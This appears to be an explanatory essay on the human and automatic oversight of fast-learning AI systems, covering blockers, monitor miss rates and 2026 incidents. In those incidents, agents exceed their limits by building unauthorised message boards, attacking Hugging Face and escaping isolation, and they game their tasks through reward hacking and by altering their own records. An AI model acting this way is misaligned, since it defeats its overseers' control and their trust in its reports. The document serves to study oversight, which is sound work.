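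Road Runner was harder because the program could score more points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, which earned it more than playing the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the program discovered that it could also die by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote. The blocker failed to stop this, probably because it looked too different from the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. The retrained version cut deaths by a factor of 20.

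Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The program kept causing them, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything it could win. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting. After the program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped choosing these actions entirely only when the researchers froze its weights and made it always take its preferred action. A system that keeps learning in this way can lose a safe habit after its supervisors have checked for it, so they have to keep checking.

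Catastrophes were easy to prevent in these games because a person could see each one coming and step in at the last moment. Blocking a bad decision whose effects appear months later would require a much better understanding of the task.

### Why a safer learner can cost more to supervise

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time needed to train a blocker:

human time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

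In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds to judge an observation, the program attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed about 120 examples of these attempts. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. A supervisor who started then would have to watch continuously for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take at least a year.

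A learner that quickly becomes mostly safe gives its supervisors few examples of the mistakes it still makes. One solution is to look for mistakes deliberately, for instance by training a separate program to cause them in a simulator.

A thousand copies pooling their experience could produce the 12 million observations in a thousandth of the time, but people would still have to judge all of them.

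### Judging a small sample

People can also teach a system what they want by judging only a small part of its behaviour. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which the program behaved better. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. It used this relation, where A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips:

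chance that a person prefers clip A = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

The chance is 73% if A is 1 higher than B and 88% if A is 2 higher. To allow for human error, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons for each simulated robot took between 35 minutes and an hour. Across all the experiments with human judges, people spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. In about an hour, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be difficult to define with a written reward.

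Christiano and colleagues also found that the program could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward unless people kept judging its behaviour during training. When the program found a new exploit, people could see it and rate that behaviour lower. If a system learned very fast, people would have to do this before it had learned much more from the mistaken reward.

The method doesn't prevent mistakes, because people see each clip only after the program has acted. It suits a simulated robot, which can fall over thousands of times, but not a car learning to stop for children. Like the blocker, it depends on a network to apply a few hours of human judgement to situations nobody has reviewed.

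### Sharing a few people among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors' attention among a large fleet of robots. The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, and each supervisor could help one robot at a time. The supervisors were programs that could already do the tasks, because people could not have kept up with the simulation.

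The best method sent help first to robots that were stuck, then to robots that were unsure what to do, and then to those likely to get stuck soon. It measured uncertainty by how much several networks, trained on different parts of the data, disagreed. At the start of training, it left stuck robots where they were so the supervisors could spend their time teaching the others.

Hoque and colleagues measured the reward the fleet earned per unit of supervisor time. With their method, the fleet earned up to 8.8 times as much as with the alternatives. However, when robot hands had to turn a cube, they dropped it more often with this method than with other methods. The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the robots to do alone, so resetting them quickly only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

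The advantage was small in a test with two people and four real robot arms. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so the networks predict different actions even when the robot doesn't need help. The mathematical model also assumes that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots without delay.

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots. One person walked among the robots, watched for trouble, pressed a key when a robot needed help and put objects back in place. The other sat at a virtual-reality station and took control of whichever robot the first had chosen. Learning to demonstrate good corrections can take weeks or months, and this split kept the second person, who needed more training, from spending time putting objects back. A model trained on past interventions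 also predicted when a robot would need help.

After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks. They completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. All the comparisons used the same two people and twelve robots, so they don't show how much worse supervision would have been with twenty robots, or how much better with six. At six robots per person, a fleet of 10,000 would need nearly 1,700 people on duty.

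In the 96-robot project described earlier, the robots learned with human corrections before they began learning without them. The stage with corrections raised average success across five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, but as the researchers added robots, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* names limited human capacity to monitor and intervene as a possible cause, along with changes in the data, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

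### What an intervention rate measures

People usually step in less often as a robot learns. *ALOE* (2026) describes robots that handle phones while a person watches, ready to take over if one is about to drop or damage a phone. People intervened often in the early rounds and less often as the robots improved. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically so that one group of people can help several robots. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, although *ARMADA* started with more interventions.

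A falling intervention rate could also mean that supervisors have stopped noticing problems. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to intervene when a robot had stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and the task. The robots still learned something from the corrections, but people might not have corrected a robot that moved steadily towards the wrong goal.

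A program can now make most of the interventions. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a supervising program alongside a single robot arm. At each decision, the program could leave the learner in control, steer the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, or run a set of preprogrammed movements. The program received a small penalty for helping, so it learned not to help more than necessary.

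Across five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the average human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a standard method that relied on a human operator. Success also rose, from 83.67% to 89.67%. Lin and colleagues kept a human override for safety, so anyone responsible for using it would still have to watch for more than 0.77% of the time.

The supervising program also had to test what the learner could do alone, because a robot that gets constant help can look more competent than it is. At regular intervals, the program stopped helping for a while and measured how far the arm got. If the learner passed several of these tests in a row, the program lengthened the next unassisted period, and if the learner strayed too far from the path, the program shortened it. People supervising a faster learner would need similar tests, or they could mistake their own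 corrections for the system's skill.

### How many people a fast learner would need

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 copies of a system each raise one event an hour that a person should review, and that each event takes 30 seconds to judge. Each hour would then bring 300,000 seconds, or 83.3 hours, of review work, so 84 people would need to be working at all times. If each person worked 40 hours a week, covering nights and weekends too would take about 350 employees.

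Eighty-four reviewers is the bare minimum, and some events would have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. If events arrived at random and took varying amounts of time to judge, the average wait for a free reviewer would be about 40 seconds. Eleven more reviewers would cut it to less than a second. A fault that all the copies shared could still make 10,000 events arrive at once, and 84 reviewers would need about an hour to judge them separately. They might finish much sooner if they noticed that the events were alike and judged a few for the whole group.

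If the copies learned at 100 times real speed and raised events at the same rate per hour of their own experience, they would raise a million events per real hour. Reviewing those events would take over 8,300 people.

Even unlimited reviewers couldn't remove the delay if each copy had to wait for a decision. At 100 times real speed, an hour of experience takes 36 seconds. One 30-second wait per hour of experience would extend that to 66 seconds and slow learning to about 55 times real speed. Even with faster hardware, the rate couldn't exceed 120 times real speed. Supervisors could let the copies continue and judge events later, but each copy would then learn from at least 50 more minutes of experience before anyone could correct it.

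An automatic filter could solve the staffing problem. If it passed only 1% of the million events to people, 84 reviewers would again be enough to judge the resulting 10,000 an hour. The copies would also rarely have to wait. Safety would then depend on the events that the filter didn't pass on.

Suppose one event in 1,000 is a serious fault. A filter that misses 10% of serious faults would let 100 of them through unreviewed every hour. To let only one through an hour, it could miss no more than 0.1%. At most 1,000 of the 10,000 events that reached people would be serious faults, so at least nine out of ten would be false alarms. Tired people start approving everything in this sort of work.

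### What automatic monitors miss

Zhai and colleagues tested 12 automatic monitors on 3,515 recordings of robots at work. Among other things, each monitor had to judge whether the robot had completed its task. The researchers report each monitor's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They don't report miss rates, but readers can estimate them because the 12 sets of scores are consistent with one another only if 17% to 18% of the recordings show failures.

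| Monitor | Accuracy | Failures missed | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.7% | 71–73% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 60–63% | 3–4% |
| VLAC-CUT | 84.3% | 27–32% | 12–13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 33–38% | 31–32% |

The Gemini and GPT models are general-purpose systems that saw frames from each recording in order. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 12 monitors but missed about seven in ten failures. Even a monitor that called every run a success would have been 82% or 83% accurate. GPT-5.5 was wrong far more often overall but missed about half as many failures as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

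Zhai and colleagues built VLAC-CUT for this purpose and trained it on recordings that people had annotated step by step, including many failed attempts. It missed about three failures in ten, and a little over half of its alarms were correct. The test recordings came from the same annotated collection as its training data, which probably gave it an advantage.

The monitors also had to spot when a robot undid some of its progress, for example by dropping an object. They were all good at recognising steps forward, which were far more common. On a measure of how well the monitors ranked steps backward, VLAC-CUT scored 39 out of 100 and the next-best monitor scored 22.

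These miss rates can't be applied directly to the staffing example, because a failed grasp differs in kind from a language model's attempt to cheat. But they show that a monitor can be accurate overall and still be bad at detecting rare events. The most accurate of these monitors missed most failures, and a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

Developers can lower the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, so that it misses less but raises more false alarms. Saunders and colleagues set their threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe in the person's records, and accepted that the blocker would also stop some harmless actions. In the staffing example, a filter that passed 10% of events instead of 1% might miss fewer faults, but would require over 830 reviewers instead of 84.

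A miss rate measured on fixed recordings may also be too low for a system that is still learning. The Road Runner program kept trying different actions, and training strengthened whichever ones earned points and got past the blocker. With pooled learners, many copies would search this way at once, and a gap that one copy found could spread to all the others at the next exchange. Supervisors would need to keep training the monitor on new examples, including some that people found by checking random events it had passed as harmless.

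### Sudden changes during training

Supervisors who test a system at intervals need it to change slowly enough that each test's results still hold when the next test begins. Many abilities improve gradually, but some appear within a short part of a training run.

The best-studied case is the induction head, a mechanism in transformer networks. It finds where the current word or part of a word appeared earlier in the text, and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. For example, if a story has introduced a character with an unusual surname, an induction head helps the model complete the surname when its first part appears again. The mechanism lets a model learn new patterns from its input without changing its weights.

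Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short window in training, when the model's ability to learn from text in its input rises abruptly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that the window didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and that small models trained on different text went through the same change. A supervisor who knew only the schedule would have had no reason to run extra tests then.

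The change also made the model worse at predicting what followed a word when it differed from what had followed that word before. The usual measure of progress averages the error over billions of words, so it can improve even as the model gets worse at some kinds of prediction. The researchers had to look at the predictions one by one to find this problem.

Tests of a system's behaviour can also miss the internal changes that precede a sudden change in behaviour. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small model's error dropped suddenly to almost zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training and disabled parts of the network in each one. Early on, the first layer helped with the task directly, probably by a cruder method. By the end, cutting its direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points,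 because induction heads in the second layer had taken over. The researchers could also track how strongly each part behaved like an induction head, which gives a supervisor more information than a test score, but they knew which mechanism to look for.

Researchers who understand a mechanism well enough may be able to predict when it will appear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in a simplified transformer, the training time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the length of the text that the model reads at once. For long texts, doubling the length would take about four times as much training. Nobody has a similar formula for when a large model might start to deceive people.

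The more suddenly a system can change, the more often supervisors have to test it. In the two-week training run that Byrnes imagines, the system would gain more than two years of experience between tests even if supervisors tested it every day.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to others. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Its researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly more often in other tests, for example by sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' goals, which the researchers had not trained it to do.

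Supervisors who saw only the cheating might have treated it as a minor fault in the programming tasks. Cursor's model had a mild fault of the same type when it learned to make invalid requests so that its failures wouldn't count, though the company reported no wider effects. Anthropic's result is a reason for supervisors to rerun all their tests as soon as they find a system cheating at anything.

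Ordinary safety training only partly corrected Anthropic's model, which then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some of the tasks it carried out as an agent. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but the bad behaviour largely didn't spread.

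## What real training runs show about detection and correction

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of AI agents that exceeded the limits their developers set, some during training and others during tests. OpenAI's accounts give dates and often times, so readers can work out how long people took to notice each problem and how long they took to stop it.

### When developers test a model during training

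Developers can schedule tests by how much computing training has used. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time training compute doubled, after adjusting for improvements in algorithms. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made an early comparison of three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the companies typically scheduled tests before deployment, during training and after deployment.

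Under a doubling rule, the time between tests grows during training. If a run used computing power at a steady rate for 64 days, the last three tests would fall on days 16, 32 and 64, so half the run would pass between the last two. In the two-week run that Byrnes imagines, the final interval would last a week and cover 15 of the system's 30 years of learning.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* compares these intervals with the induction-head research described earlier, in which the ability to learn from text in the input emerged fully while computing increased fivefold. Testing at every doubling of computing would put at least two tests within that increase. The assessment adds that some other change might take a threefold increase or less, so the longer interval Anthropic used at the time could be unsafe.

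If a new test is required only when the total computing used doubles, reinforcement learning could happen entirely between tests, even though it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. For example, adding 40% to the computing already used would not by itself require a new test.

OpenAI's later rules depend more on what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment if a model reaches High capability, meaning that it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from the EU's AI Act, applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal ones.

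Developers can miss behaviour they didn't think to test for, however often they test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways once a few employees began using it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic later said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what the company intended. It has since added a test that gives the model a faulty task with no permitted solution.

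### Bad habits from training

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, including one it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in many of the tasks the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board.

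Some agents also earned rewards by cheating. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. Training then made this kind of behaviour more likely. As with Cursor's model, a trick that a few copies discover can spread to all later copies. OpenAI thinks rewarding this cheating probably made the July agents more likely to set up their own message board.

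OpenAI discovered these trends only when it reviewed the records after the July incident. Its technical report says that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A supervisor who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

### Pooling that nobody authorised

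In early July, OpenAI resumed a test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

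This was memory sharing, since the agents' weights stayed fixed during the test. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. They later divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

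METR concludes that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. Some ran experiments that might have ruined their own chances of passing, to get information for the rest. This is good evidence that pooling helped, though it doesn't show how many times faster pooling made them.

The pooled notes also spread a false belief that the scoring program would check how an agent had found its answer. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers that their tasks asked for, but they expected to fail this check. They had read about it in a published paper, but OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it. METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so hundreds of copies spent days trying to get around a nonexistent check.

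Agents also passed on permission that none of them had the authority to give. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some posted objections on the board.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among them. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later gave a model the instructions and software its customers use, the model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a released product would behave this way.

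The agents sent more than 500 messages and files an hour to the board on average. Five people could have read them all as they arrived, at 30 seconds each. Checking a random sample of agents might have been enough to find the problem with less effort. If OpenAI launched 40,000 agents (an invented total), the 1,200 would be 3% of them, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 1,200 about 95% of the time. But each agent's record was extremely long, and someone would have had to decide to look.

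### How long people took to notice

OpenAI's two accounts of the summer, together with news reports on September, give these dates:

| Event | Began | Someone at OpenAI noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training build a message board | 12 May | About 26 May | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
| Agents take control of the shared service | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
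| Agents build a new board | 8 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI disabled it on 20 July |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | The attack had ended by 13 July |
| A model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 18 minutes | OpenAI halted training |

In May and June, the long delays came after someone had noticed the agents' activity. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the agents kept using it for another six weeks. On 27 June, an automatic alert led staff to trace suspicious activity to the test and the board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the leaders handling the next incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

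OpenAI then repaired the service, which also erased the board but did not change the model. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had regained internet access by just after midnight on 8 July. They had a new board later that day.

The attack was different because OpenAI didn't know about it at all. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

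An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to its own agents, but the alert was about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, not the attack. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. It might still have learned of it from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

By September, OpenAI was much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that its monitoring system flagged the new breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, while training was still running.

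One fast response doesn't show how well the system would work in general, so OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, and they might do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. An alert would also have helped only if people had acted on it, and on 27 June they had failed to act on one.

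The replay also depends on accurate records. Some of the July agents tried to alter their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, where a monitor could have found them. OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

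METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

These lags come only from incidents that someone discovered and a company chose to disclose. Incidents that nobody has noticed yet are missing, so the typical lag could be much longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically.

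Most of the agents in the table were also using what they had already learned, without updating their weights as they acted. A system in the middle of Byrnes's two-week run would be learning about 780 times as fast as a person. In the nine days OpenAI took to trace the attack, it would learn as much as a person does in 19 years, and even in September's 18 minutes it would learn about ten days' worth.

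### Stopping every copy

After OpenAI identified the model responsible, it needed several more days to stop all use of that model and its relatives. It began ending the tests on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family that was still in use.

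OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" that can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own way to shut down.

Most of the delay between a fault and a shutdown now comes from people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process could take an hour, in which Byrnes's system would do more than a month of learning, compared with less than eight hours of learning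 during the 35-second shutdown itself.

Under the new rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the test continue on 27 June. They let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The company is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

### Training pauses

The earlier arguments about supervision assume that developers can pause training, and in 2026 both companies did so after serious incidents. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the computer systems in which models train and to extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run while it studied models' behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI said much of the work on its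 Astra models was still on hold until it could meet the new security rules.

The breach of 20 September happened about a month after that announcement. The new barriers had left a gap, but the new monitoring detected the breach within minutes. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Anthropic paused only part of its training. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that, for several weeks, Anthropic stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the settings in which a model practises its tasks) to train unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according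 to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Pausing only risky tasks disrupts training less than pausing everything, but developers have to know which tasks are risky. OpenAI's message board began with an agent looking for a missing file about proteins, a task unrelated to hacking. A pause that covered only cybersecurity tasks would have let that training continue.

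Pausing also sets a company back if its competitors carry on. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incidents.

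OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TheZvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to return to the base model and train it again by reinforcement learning. This is like restoring an earlier checkpoint, and the next attempt could produce the same fault if its cause remains.

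### A safety case before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in other industries, because new and complex behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

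The proposal covers how developers train a model, how they contain it and how they monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the review. After the training team has written its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a discovery such as a security flaw could undermine the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

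These rules address several of the failures from the summer. Developers would look for faulty tasks before training on them, and a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. Discovering a message board would also be a reason to reopen the safety case, even if the people on call thought the test could continue. But the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. The proposal would give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and let auditors see enough to verify it.

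The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automatic graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reward depended on that reasoning, a model could learn to omit its plans to cheat, and supervisors would lose one of their best sources of warning. The article also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A system that kept learning from its users after release would need different rules, or its updates would have to count as part of training.

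By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems. During training and before deployment, it also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

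On 1 December, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

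This rule would require a review each time a model improved by a certain amount, however little time or computing that took. A model that learns very fast might reach several review points within days, and would have to stop at each one until the review was finished.

OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which measures a model's error in predicting text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It may also not reflect changes in behavior. OpenAI's research model learned in training to cheat and to pass messages to other agents, and a model can pick up such habits without getting better at predicting text.
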